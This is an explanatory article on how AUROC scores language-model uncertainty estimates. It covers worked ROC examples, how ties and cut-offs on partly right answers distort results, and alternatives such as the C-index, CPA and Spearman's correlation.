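# AUROC and its alternatives for scoring uncertainty estimates

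## What does AUROC measure when it is used to score an uncertainty estimate?

An uncertainty estimate is a number that accompanies a model's answer and is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A confidence score is the same thing with the sign reversed. Much of the recent interest in these numbers comes from language models, which write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A program built on a language model can use a good uncertainty estimate to decide when to hold back an answer or send the question to a person. Researchers have proposed more than a hundred methods for producing these estimates, and they usually compare them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. It is 1 if every wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than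 every right answer, and 0.5 on average if the uncertainties are random numbers.

### The steps of an evaluation

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for language models, begins its account of evaluation with the problem that uncertainty has no ground truth. Researchers therefore test an uncertainty estimate against something that does have one, which in most of the literature is whether the answer was correct.

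An evaluation has four steps. A model answers a large set of questions that have reference answers. A correctness function compares each answer with its reference and labels it right or wrong. The method under test gives each answer an uncertainty, without access to the label. Finally, a measure such as AUROC compares the uncertainties with the labels and returns a single number.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) is a typical case. It tested OPT language models from 2022, with up to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets: CoQA, where the model reads a passage before it answers, and TriviaQA, where it answers from memory. Its correctness function counted an answer as right if it scored above 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap by the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share. The largest model got 82.3%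 of CoQA and 50.6% of TriviaQA right, so the base error rate (the share of all answers that are wrong) was about 18% on CoQA and 49% on TriviaQA. Other researchers require an exact match with the reference, or ask a second language model to judge. The AUROC calculation treats the resulting labels as correct, whichever rule produced them.

*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into four groups, and one example of each is described here. Sequence likelihood is the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, computed by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens (words or pieces of words). A low likelihood means high uncertainty. Agreement between samples is how similar the model's answers are when it is asked the same question several times, with some randomness in the output. Semantic entropy,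 which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, also uses several sampled answers, but it groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups. Stated confidence is the model's reply when the prompt asks how sure it is.

An example from Kuhn and colleagues shows why grouping answers by meaning matters. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three wordings but 0.33 over the two meanings. The lower value fits much better with the total probability of 0.9 that the model gives to Paris.

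Semantic entropy gives one score per question, while sequence likelihood gives a score for a specific answer. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) reserves the term "uncertainty" for the first kind of score and "confidence" for the second, and reports that answer-specific scores were generally better at predicting whether the answer was right. AUROC can be calculated the same way for both kinds, because it only requires a score for each graded answer.

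### The curve and the area under it

Take ten answers, six right (R) and four wrong (W), and two methods that rank them differently. Each list runs from the most confident answer to the least:

- Method P: W R R R R R R W W W
- Method Q: R R R W W R R W R W

Now imagine a program that flags every answer whose uncertainty reaches some threshold. Two rates describe how well it does. The true positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of right answers that it flags, in other words its false alarms. If the threshold is very high the program flags nothing and both rates are zero. Lowering the threshold brings in the answers one at a time from the least confident end. Every wrong answer adds 1/4 to the true positive rate and every right answer adds 1/6 to the false positive rate. For method Q the sequence goes like this:

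| Answers flagged | Latest one | Right answers flagged (false alarms) | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0/6 | 0/4 |
| 1 | W | 0/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 | R | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | W | 1/6 | 2/4 |
| 4 | R | 2/6 | 2/4 |
| 5 | R | 3/6 | 2/4 |
| 6 | W | 3/6 | 3/4 |
| 7 | W | 3/6 | 4/4 |
| 8 | R | 4/6 | 4/4 |
| 9 | R | 5/6 | 4/4 |
| 10 | R | 6/6 | 4/4 |

The ROC curve plots false alarms on the horizontal axis and flagged wrong answers on the vertical axis. It is a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right, with a step up for each wrong answer and a step across for each correct answer.

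The area under the staircase is the sum of its columns. Each step across belongs to one right answer and forms the top of a column 1/6 wide. The column's height is the share of wrong answers that the program had already flagged, meaning those with a higher uncertainty than this right answer. Each column therefore represents the pairs in which the method correctly gave a wrong answer less confidence than this right answer. For method Q, the six columns represent 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 such pairs. That makes 17 of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.708.

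Method P's curve is simpler. It rises immediately to 3/4, stays flat across the whole width, and rises the last quarter at the right edge, where the program flags the wrong answer in which the method had the most confidence. Each of the six columns contains three correctly ordered pairs, so 18 of the 24 pairs are in order and the AUROC is 0.75.

Nothing in this reasoning depends on there being ten answers. For any set of graded answers,

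AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of right answers × number of wrong answers).

Method P has a higher AUROC than method Q by a single pair, although P's most confident answer is wrong. That one answer puts six pairs in the wrong order, while Q has seven pairs in the wrong order, spread over three of its wrong answers. AUROC gives every pair the same weight wherever it falls in the ranking, but someone who meant to act only on the three most confident answers would do better with Q, which has all three right.

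AUROC is the same whether the task is to find errors or to find correct answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that swapping the two classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pair as it was. A value below 0.5 means that the scores rank more pairs the wrong way than the right way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, report such a case for systems in which several language-model agents pass messages to one another. With Qwen3-4B on medical questions, stated confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.428 in one arrangement of the agents.

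### Ties and changes of scale

When a right and a wrong answer have exactly the same uncertainty, no threshold can flag one without the other. Lowering the threshold brings in the whole tied group together, so the curve moves up and across in one diagonal line. The formula gives ties half credit because the area below the diagonal is half of the rectangle around it. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019) quotes Fawcett's 2006 reasoning: the order inside a tied group is unknown, so the curve should show expected performance, "the average of the pessimistic and optimistic segments". Statisticians had already reached the same quantity through the Mann–Whitney U statistic, a standard test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper from ecology, explains that U divided by the number of pairs equals the area with diagonals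 included.

Ties are rare with sequence likelihoods, which have many decimal places, but common with stated confidences if a model keeps to a few round figures. Suppose method Q could report only two values, 90% for its first five answers and 80% for the other five. Each group would contain three right and two wrong answers. Of the 24 pairs, six would be in order, six reversed and twelve tied. Ties count as half, so the AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. If the break came after the seventh answer instead, the AUROC would be 0.667. Method P, with the break in the middle, drops only from 0.75 to 0.708. A low AUROC for a coarse score can therefore mean either that the model is poor at identifying its wrong answers or that the few available values hid a better ranking.

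Kuhn and colleagues tested a measure that produces ties. Besides semantic entropy, they tried counting the different meanings among ten sampled answers, which gives a whole number from one to ten. On CoQA, the average count was 1.27 for questions that the model answered correctly and 1.77 for the rest. These averages imply that the count was exactly one for at least 73% of the correctly answered questions and at least 23% of the others. At least about a sixth of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer must therefore have been tied. The count reached an AUROC of 0.66 on CoQA, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, where the counts spread out more, the gap was smaller, at 0.79 compared with 0.83. Ties probably explain part of this pattern, though semantic entropy also uses the model's probabilities and the count does not.

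AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if one takes their logarithms, squares a set of probabilities or multiplies everything by a hundred. Rounding can change it, because rounding merges distinct values. Since AUROC ignores the size of the scores, it cannot detect overconfidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested an image classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, yet the AUROC of its probabilities was 97%. The 86% is badly misleading at face value, but the probabilities sort right answers from wrong ones very well because the right answers mostly had even higher probabilities. For this reason, Lin and colleagues treat overconfidence as a separate problem, to be corrected by a later adjustment once the ranking is informative.

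### How AUROC became the standard

ROC analysis was used in signal detection theory long before language models existed. Medical researchers interpret the area under the curve as the probability that a test ranks a diseased patient as more suspicious than a healthy one. Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper did much to make AUROC a standard measure for detecting neural network errors. They wanted a common set of tasks and measures for detecting a classifier's mistakes, and their baseline used the highest class probability as the confidence score.

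They argued for AUROC over the accuracy of the error detector because, when errors are rare, a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right. Measuring missed errors and false alarms separately avoids that problem but requires a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how the application trades one against the other. AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold. They reported AUROCs of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, and 82% on film reviews.

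But they call AUROC "not ideal" when one class is far more common than the other, so they also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which takes into account how many of the flagged answers are really wrong. On MNIST, where only 1.7% of the answers were errors, the AUROC for finding those errors was 97%, while the area under the precision–recall curve was 48%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with showing how to evaluate a related kind of detector, which recognises inputs unlike the training data.

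Kuhn and colleagues carried AUROC over to free-form answers and gave a reason for preferring it there. The Brier score, the mean squared error of a stated probability, needs a probability that the answer is right. A language model supplies a probability for one string of words, and to get the probability of a meaning one would have to add up every possible way of phrasing it, which is not feasible. The argument is sound for scores derived from the model's likelihoods. It has less force for stated confidences, because a model that replies "80%" has supplied a probability, and the Brier score can be applied to it directly. (Readers who look up the paper's definition of AUROC will find right and wrong answers the wrong way round, evidently a slip, since the results treat higher values as better.)

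Later work has mostly done the same. In 2025, Xia and colleagues compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B using AUROC and one measure based on rejecting answers. They cited established practice as their reason for focusing on how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues, working with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, turned each output's grade into a binary error label and reported AUROC as a test of "threshold-free error ranking".

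The 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues covers 159 papers, drawn from earlier surveys and recent editions of the main conferences. Of these, 146 test their scores against correctness, and 81 of the 146 report only ranking measures, which test whether the scores are in the right order. The survey gives no overall total for ranking measures, but a count by paper from its tables shows that 123 of the 159 (77%) use at least one. Only 39, about a quarter, report any measure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The ranking figures are not for AUROC alone, because the survey also classes the area under the precision–recall curve and several measures based on rejection as ranking measures.

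### What AUROC does well, and two complaints

AUROC is popular for good reasons. A research group proposing a new method usually has no particular application in mind, and AUROC lets it postpone deciding how many false alarms to accept for each error caught. Methods also express uncertainty in different units, such as an entropy, a log-likelihood, a count of meanings, or a percentage stated by the model. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can compare all of these without conversion, and a method need not produce probabilities at all. Some of the scores that Lin and colleagues propose, for example, could be 10 as easily as 0.4, and neither number means anything by itself. Chance level is also 0.5 whatever the base error rate, whereas for the area under the precision–recall curve it changes with the share of errors in the data. For a first comparison of methods on the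 same answers, with labels that really are either right or wrong, few measures are more convenient.

Lin and colleagues used AUROC, but they say that it works only with binary labels and that its value is hard to interpret.

AUROC's need for binary labels also affected their own experiments, which used OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also judged the answers, giving each a correctness score between 0 and 1, and they labelled answers scoring above 0.7 as correct. Answers scoring 0.69 and 0 therefore got the same label, as did answers scoring 0.71 and 1. They also tested whether an uncertainty estimate predicts how often the model gets a question right over 20 attempts. They could not use AUROC for this test because that frequency is a fraction rather than a binary label.

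An AUROC of 0.75 is hard to interpret because it describes random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and users do not see a model's answers in such pairs. A user cannot work out from it how many errors a threshold would catch, or how accurate the remaining answers would be. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale in a footnote, from "fail" for 50–60% to "excellent" for 90% and over, and called it debatable and imprecise.

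Relative gains in AUROC can look misleadingly small because a random ranking already scores 0.5. Liu and colleagues report average relative gains of 6.1% in AUROC and 47.6% in the prediction rejection ratio, on which a random ranking scores 0. The ratio compares the gain from rejecting uncertain answers with the gain from a perfect ranking, here judged by the accuracy of the answers kept. The two averages could be misread as showing that their method does little for the ranking and a lot for rejection. In one of their settings, with Qwen3-4B on medical questions, AUROC rose from 0.649 to 0.742 and the ratio from 0.254 to 0.410, gains of 14% and 61%. AUROC's margin over 0.5 rose from 0.149 to 0.242, a gain of 62%.

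As an alternative to AUROC, Lin and colleagues adopted the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which is the average accuracy of the answers kept as one rejects more of the uncertain ones. It accepts fractional grades, and each point on the curve shows the accuracy one would get by rejecting a given share of answers. In one of their tests, keeping only the more confident half of the questions raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%.

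## Why does AUROC fit badly when answers can be partly right?

Many answers are partly right. One TriviaQA question asks what championship dragon boat racing requires besides a long boat, a team of paddlers and a sweeper to steer. The reference answer is "a drummer and drum". *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo replied "A drummer". AUROC cannot give this reply partial credit. A researcher who grades answers on a finer scale must first choose a cut-off, then count every answer above it as right and every answer below it as wrong.

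### Where graded quality comes from

Graded quality is a correctness value that can lie between 0 (wholly wrong) and 1 (wholly right). ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score that Kuhn and colleagues converted to right-or-wrong labels with a threshold of 0.3, is already graded. It divides the length of the longest shared sequence of words by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall). The common F1 version is the harmonic mean of the two. "A drummer" has a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/4, so its F1 is 0.67. Versions that use only recall would give it 0.5.

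An answer with a middling overlap score is not always half right. In the same data, GPT-3.5-turbo answered "Tommy" where the reference was "little tommy stout", and "Notts County" where the reference was misspelt as "nots county". Both answers have an F1 of 0.5, but the first is incomplete and the second is entirely right. Scoring errors like this would remain even if nobody used a cut-off.

Judging models can also grade answers on a scale. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to rate each answer's consistency with the reference from 0 to 100. Recent tests of expert work give the judge more detailed scoring criteria. In *FrontierScience* (2026), a judging model awards up to 10 points, including fractions of a point, using a rubric written for the problem. *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, has four levels from 0 to 3, where 2 means that the core judgment is correct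 but the answer leaves out something important, such as key evidence or a verification step.

For long answers, researchers often grade each claim separately. *FActScore* (2023) breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the share that a chosen source supports. A model can raise this score by writing less and making only safe claims, so later measures add a form of recall. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines recall as the number of supported facts divided by a fixed quota K, with a maximum of 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and the share of facts supported.

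Finally, one can grade a question instead of an answer, as Lin and colleagues did in the test over 20 attempts where they could not use AUROC. That grade still depended on a cut-off of 0.7 on the judge's score, which they had used to label each attempt right or wrong.

### What a cut-off throws away

Suppose four answers, a, b, c and d, have quality 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. Method X ranks them b, c, a, d from most to least confident, and method Y ranks them a, d, b, c. The AUROC of each method depends on the cut-off:

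| Cut-off | Right | Wrong | AUROC of X | AUROC of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | a, b, c | d | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | a, b | c, d | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.8 | a | b, c, d | 1/3 | 1 |

Each method puts two pairs in the wrong order. X gives the perfect answer a less confidence than b and c, while Y gives the worthless answer d more confidence than b and c. With the cut-off at 0.3, AUROC only compares d with the other three answers, so it counts both of Y's mistakes and neither of X's. At 0.8, it only compares a with the others, so it counts both of X's mistakes and neither of Y's. At 0.5, it counts one mistake for each method. The C-index would compare all six pairs and score the methods equally, because each puts four pairs in the right order.

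If k of n answers pass the cut-off, AUROC uses k × (n − k) of the n × (n − 1)/2 possible pairs. With 100 answers, that is at most 2,500 of 4,950 pairs, or about half. If only ten of them pass, it is 900 pairs, or 18%. When answers are simply right or wrong, leaving out the other pairs loses no information, because both answers in each pair are equally good. When quality is graded, the omitted pairs include some in which one answer is clearly better, such as a and b, or c and d. The remaining pairs all have equal weight, so with a cut-off of 0.5, a pair of answers with qualities 0.51 and 0.49 counts as much as a pair with qualities 1 and 0.

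The result can also depend on whether an answer that scores exactly at the cut-off counts as right. Lin and colleagues count an answer as right only if its score is above the cut-off, while Huang and colleagues also accept a score equal to it. With a cut-off of 0.7, answer b, which scores exactly 0.7, is wrong under the first rule and right under the second. Y then beats X under the first rule, with an AUROC of 1 against 1/3, and ties with X under the second. Scores with many decimal places rarely equal the cut-off, but judges often give round numbers.

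Published cut-offs for counting an answer as correct vary widely. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.5 for several evaluations with ROUGE-L, 0.3 for another word-overlap score, and 0.9 for a similarity score computed by a small language model. Two of the papers it lists tried a range of cut-offs from 0.1 to 1. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was above 0.1.

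Cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.5 give very different results in practice. If the reference is one word and an n-word answer contains it, the F1 is 2/(n + 1). Such answers can be up to 18 words long and still count as correct with a cut-off of 0.1, but only up to two words long with a cut-off of 0.5. One TriviaQA question asks for the name of the mechanical shark in *Jaws*. The answer "The shark was called Bruce" would have an F1 of 0.33, so it would pass at 0.3 and fail at 0.5. Santilli and colleagues compared ROUGE-L labels with human judgments and found that the best cut-off differed between two question sets and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were.

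The problem is older than language models. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes how researchers with real-valued outcomes resort to "thresholding artificially" to use ROC analysis, and proposes CPA, a measure that combines the results from every cut-off. In their 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues still define the label for ranking measures as 0 or 1 and put correlation measures for continuous targets in a separate category.

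### Experiments that moved the cut-off

Huang and colleagues tested how much the cut-off for counting an answer as correct affects AUROC on real answers. They used ROUGE-L to grade GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to 11,322 TriviaQA questions. They then compared sequence likelihood, semantic entropy, three scores based on agreement between samples, and stated confidence, recomputing each method's AUROC as they raised the cut-off and kept the answers, grades and uncertainties fixed. Sequence likelihood had a lower AUROC than the other methods at cut-offs below 0.2, but the highest at cut-offs above 0.8.

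An answer can pass a cut-off below 0.2 by sharing little more than a word with the reference, but to pass one above 0.8 it must match nearly the whole wording. Likelihood is the probability of one exact wording, which may be why it does better with the stricter cut-off, though Huang and colleagues did not test that explanation. They object that there seems to be no principled way to set the cut-off, so a paper could report likelihood as the best or the worst method without doing anything unusual.

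They found similar inconsistencies with Llama 2 7B, with other grading methods, and with two other measures, the areas under the precision–recall and accuracy–rejection curves. The accuracy–rejection curve has this problem only if one first converts the grades into binary labels.

The effect was larger on Meadow, a set of 1,000 papers about COVID-19. The model generates a title from each abstract, and ROUGE-L compares it with the published title. Scores on Meadow are more spread out than on TriviaQA, where most are close to 0 or 1, so each change of cut-off moves many answers from one class to the other. No amount of overlap clearly separates right titles from wrong ones, because a title can share half its words with the published one and be just as good. Huang and colleagues proposed the rank-calibration error (RCE) partly to avoid choosing a cut-off.

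Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) ran a related check on long answers in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* Three models from 2023 each wrote about 2,000 long answers on topics from Wikipedia, and a larger model checked the claims. Quality was F1@32, and the main analysis counted anything below 0.5 as an error. For three of their methods, one of them simply the length of the answer, they also tried cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7:

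| Model | Cut-off | Answers that pass | AUROC, sequence likelihood | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 1,249 | 0.540 | 0.506 | 0.469 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5 | 516 | 0.559 | 0.509 | 0.483 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7 | 127 | 0.660 | 0.582 | 0.478 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.3 | 1,006 | 0.562 | 0.558 | 0.499 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 270 | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.499 |
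| Llama 2 13B | 0.7 | 26 | 0.566 | 0.678 | 0.497 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 869 | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.483 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5 | 212 | 0.522 | 0.530 | 0.502 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7 | 30 | 0.466 | 0.421 | 0.520 |

The methods keep the same order for Llama 2 7B, though likelihood's lead over semantic entropy grows from 0.034 to 0.078. For Llama 2 13B, semantic entropy overtakes likelihood at 0.7. For Mistral 7B, semantic entropy moves slightly ahead at 0.5 and drops to last at 0.7, where answer length ranks first.

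These reversals are weaker evidence than the TriviaQA result. Mistral's gap at 0.5 is only 0.008, and each of those two AUROCs had a standard deviation of about 0.02 when the answers were resampled. At 0.7, with 26 or 30 passing answers, chance would typically shift an AUROC by 0.05 or 0.06. There is stronger evidence that a strict cut-off can leave too few answers on one side to compare methods. At 0.9, no answer from Llama 2 13B or Mistral 7B passed, so their AUROCs were undefined.

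The formula for F1@32 helps explain why so few answers passed. An answer with s claims, all supported, scores 2s/(32 + s) if s is at most 32. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.476, which counts as an error in the main analysis. A fully supported answer needs at least 11 claims to pass at 0.5, 18 at 0.7 and 27 at 0.9. The median answer from Llama 2 13B had 19 claims, so it would have scored only about 0.75 even if every claim were supported. For this model, the cut-offs at 0.7 and 0.9 largely test whether the answer was long enough.

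In another, more reassuring check, they kept the cut-off at 0.5 but applied it first to the share of claims supported and then to recall. For Llama 2 13B this changed the number of errors from 1,262 to 1,879, and the two sets of labels agreed only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.19, where 1 is full agreement). Yet the two AUROC rankings of 45 methods had a correlation of 0.96, and the correlations for the other two models were 0.90 and 0.84. The broad ranking can therefore stay similar even when the labels change a great deal, but a high correlation over 45 methods, some of them consistently poor, does not guarantee that the same method comes first.

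Agnimo and colleagues also used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the passages of each answer that contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Of 1,959 answers from Llama 2 7B, 62% had at least one marked passage. If an answer counts as an error only when at least 10% of its text is marked, the base error rate falls to 26%. With a threshold of 25%, it falls to 7%.

Counting an answer as wrong if any passage was marked may also have hidden a difference between methods here. The researchers ranked 45 methods by prediction rejection ratio, once for contradictions and once for unsupported statements. With that label, the two rankings agreed, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.92 for the three models. When the researchers graded answers by the share of text marked instead, the correlations were negative, between −0.12 and −0.56. But the rankings were positively correlated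 again when methods were scored by the rank correlation between uncertainty and the marked share, so the reversal depends on the measure as well as the grading.

### When a cut-off is harmless, and when it is right

If every answer has a quality of exactly 0 or 1, the choice of cut-off makes no difference. Some grading methods come close to this on short factual questions. Santilli and colleagues found that labels from judging models were much less sensitive to the cut-off than labels from the F1 version of ROUGE-L. The same was true of AlignScore, a model trained to estimate whether one text supports another. Its scores clearly separated the answers people called right from those they called wrong, so moving the cut-off changed few labels.

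The choice of cut-off has little effect on AUROC when the answers with middling grades are few compared with the smaller class. Raising the cut-off relabels only the answers it passes, from right to wrong. AUROC can change by at most the larger of these answers' share of the right answers before the move and their share of the wrong answers after it. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, 600 have grades near 1, 380 near 0 and 20 in between. The shares are 20/620 and 20/400, so moving the cut-off across the middle changes no method's AUROC by more than 0.05. If instead 960 answers are near 1 and 20 near 0, the second share is 20/40, and the same 20 answers could change an AUROC by as much as 0.5. A histogram with two tall peaks is therefore not enough to show that the cut-off is safe. TriviaQA had such peaks, and likelihood still went from last to first. Recomputing the AUROC at two or three cut-offs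 is a better test, and takes little extra work once the answers have grades.

Cut-offs can also be useful, because many decisions have only two outcomes and some tasks have a real pass mark. *K-Bench* (2026) scores AI agents from 0 to 10 on scientific tasks submitted by users, and defines an 8 as work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. A laboratory deciding which outputs to forward without further checks can reasonably treat a 7 and an 8 differently. With the cut-off at 8, AUROC is the probability that an acceptable output has lower uncertainty than an unacceptable one, which is what the laboratory wants to know about the ranking. AUROC then ignores the difference between a 2 and a 5, which is reasonable if both go back for rework.

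A cut-off can also reduce the effect of noise in a judge's scores. If a judge would give the same answer 0.8 on one occasion and 0.9 on another, a measure that rewards methods for ranking a 0.9 answer above a 0.8 answer is partly rewarding luck. With a cut-off well away from both values, the two answers get the same label, so their order doesn't affect the result.

These arguments only work if the cut-off comes from the task and the researcher fixes it before looking at the results. A task can have more than one such cut-off. In *LabOPBench*, answers with core errors or dangerous recommendations score 0, while a score of 2 or more means the core judgment is correct. Someone screening for dangerous advice would put the cut-off between 0 and 1, and someone who only needs the main conclusion would put it between 1 and 2. As X and Y showed, one method can be better for the first purpose and another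 for the second, so it makes sense to report both AUROCs.

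## Which measures use graded quality directly?

The simplest way to avoid a cut-off is to use the concordance index, or C-index, which compares every pair of answers that differ in quality, however small the difference. AUROC also compares pairs, but only those with one right and one wrong answer. The C-index comes from medical research on survival, where researchers use it to test whether patients with higher risk scores die sooner.

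### Counting pairs

Call a pair concordant if the better answer has the higher confidence, discordant if it has the lower confidence, and tied if both have the same confidence. Then

C-index = (concordant pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (pairs of unequal quality).

If quality can only be 0 or 1, every pair of answers with unequal quality has one right and one wrong answer. The number of such pairs is the number of right answers times the number of wrong ones, and a pair is concordant when the right answer has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these pairs that are concordant, so it is identical to the concordance index on right-or-wrong labels.

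The four answers from the previous section show what changes when there are grades. Method X ranks them b, c, a, d from most to least confident, and method Y ranks them a, d, b, c.

| Pair | Qualities | Method X | Method Y | Cut-offs that separate the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1.0 and 0.7 | wrong order | right order | 1 |
| a, c | 1.0 and 0.4 | wrong order | right order | 2 |
| a, d | 1.0 and 0 | right order | right order | 3 |
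| b, c | 0.7 and 0.4 | right order | right order | 1 |
| b, d | 0.7 and 0 | right order | wrong order | 2 |
| c, d | 0.4 and 0 | right order | wrong order | 1 |

Each method has a C-index of 4/6, or 0.667.

Two older statistics use the same counts. Somers' D is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of pairs of unequal quality. It runs from −1 to 1, and the C-index is (D + 1)/2. Kendall's tau has the same numerator, but in its basic form it divides by all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For X and Y, where no two answers have the same quality, both statistics equal (4 − 2)/6, or 1/3.

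Tau, Somers' D and the C-index differ when answers share a grade. Tau includes pairs of equal quality in its denominator, so even a perfect ranking cannot reach 1 when such pairs exist. The highest possible tau is about 0.75 if the answers divide evenly among four grades, and about 0.5 if half are right and half wrong. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) proves that Somers' D and the C-index still reach 1 in these cases if and only if quality never falls as confidence rises. Under these two measures, a method loses no credit for giving different confidences to two answers with the same grade, but it loses half the credit for a pair if it gives the same confidence to answers with different grades. Other versions of these statistics treat ties differently, so a paper that reports one should state its formula.

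*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) used the C-index to study language models that mark students' work. Fourteen models, from StableLM 2 1.6B to GPT-5, marked answers to 14 questions on scales of 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. Each model marked each answer five times, and 14 methods were used to calculate uncertainty from the five outputs. AUROC tested whether wrong marks had higher uncertainty than right ones. The C-index also tested whether uncertainty was higher when the mark was further from the human experts' mark.

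The researchers ranked the methods separately for each combination of model, question and prompting style, then averaged the ranks. The order of the 14 methods was the same on AUROC and the C-index, except that the methods in sixth and eighth place swapped. The entropy of the five marks came first on both, with an average rank of 4.71 on AUROC and 5.44 on the C-index. The average ranks were closer together on the C-index, which suggests that the leading methods beat the others less consistently. Averaging over so many settings can also hide reversals in individual settings, and the ranks varied considerably between questions.

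Ties must have been common in this test, because five marks on a four-point scale can produce only six different entropies. The entropy is zero whenever all five marks agree.

The test also has a weakness, because it ranks marking errors by size, which depends on the distances between marks. Li and colleagues warn that these distances are not comparable, so the step from 0 to 1 may be larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3. The C-index needs only an order, but the order of the errors can depend on this spacing. Marking a 3 as a 1 is worse than marking it as a 2 on any ordered scale, but whether it is also worse than marking a 0 as a 1 depends on the spacing, which is unknown.

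### Averaging over every cut-off

Like AUROC, the C-index gives every pair it counts the same weight, however close the two qualities are. The coefficient of predictive ability (CPA), from *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, gives more weight to pairs further apart in the quality ranking. It does this by taking a weighted average of the AUROCs at every cut-off.

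A plain average would ignore the fact that the AUROCs rest on different numbers of pairs. For the four answers, the cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.8 each compare three pairs and the one at 0.5 compares four. CPA weights each cut-off by its number of pairs, here 3/10, 4/10 and 3/10:

CPA of X = 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.7

CPA of Y = 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7

In general, a cut-off with k of the n answers below it gets a weight proportional to k(n − k), its number of pairs. If all the qualities differ, these products add up to n(n² − 1)/6 over all the cut-offs, so the weight of each is

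w = 6k(n − k) ÷ (n(n² − 1)).

If some answers share a grade, there is one cut-off between each grade and the next, and the weights are still proportional to k(n − k).

These weights turn CPA back into a count of pairs. AUROC divides the number of correctly ordered pairs by k(n − k), and the weight multiplies by the same number, so the two cancel. Each pair then counts once for every cut-off that separates its two answers. The last column of the table gives these counts, which add up to 10. X and Y each get two pairs wrong, one that counts once and one that counts twice, so both have a CPA of 7/10. A method that ranked the answers b, a, d, c would also get two pairs wrong and have a C-index of 4/6, but both pairs are neighbours and count only once, so its CPA would be 8/10.

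The universal ROC curve uses the same weights to average the ROC curves for the different cut-offs. It shows the weighted average share of wrong answers flagged at each false-alarm rate, and the area under it is the CPA. X and Y have equal areas but different curves. At a false-alarm rate of 40%, X flags an average of 60% of the wrong answers and Y flags 50%. At 80%, X flags 80% and Y flags all of them.

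### The link to Spearman's correlation

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of values. When all the qualities differ, CPA = (ρ + 1)/2. The proof is short if the confidences all differ too.

Each answer has a quality rank q, from 1 (worst) to n (best), and a confidence rank r, from 1 (least confident) to n (most confident). The weight of a pair of answers is the difference between their quality ranks. Then 2 × CPA − 1 is the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight of all pairs.

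In the numerator, each answer's q is added once for each of the r − 1 answers with less confidence and subtracted once for each of the n − r answers with more. Its coefficient is therefore 2r − n − 1, which is twice the difference between r and the average rank. Summing over all the answers gives 2n times the covariance of q and r. The denominator is the numerator's value for a perfect ranking, where r equals q, so it is 2n times the variance of the ranks. Since q and r both run from 1 to n, they have the same variance, and the covariance divided by that variance is ρ.

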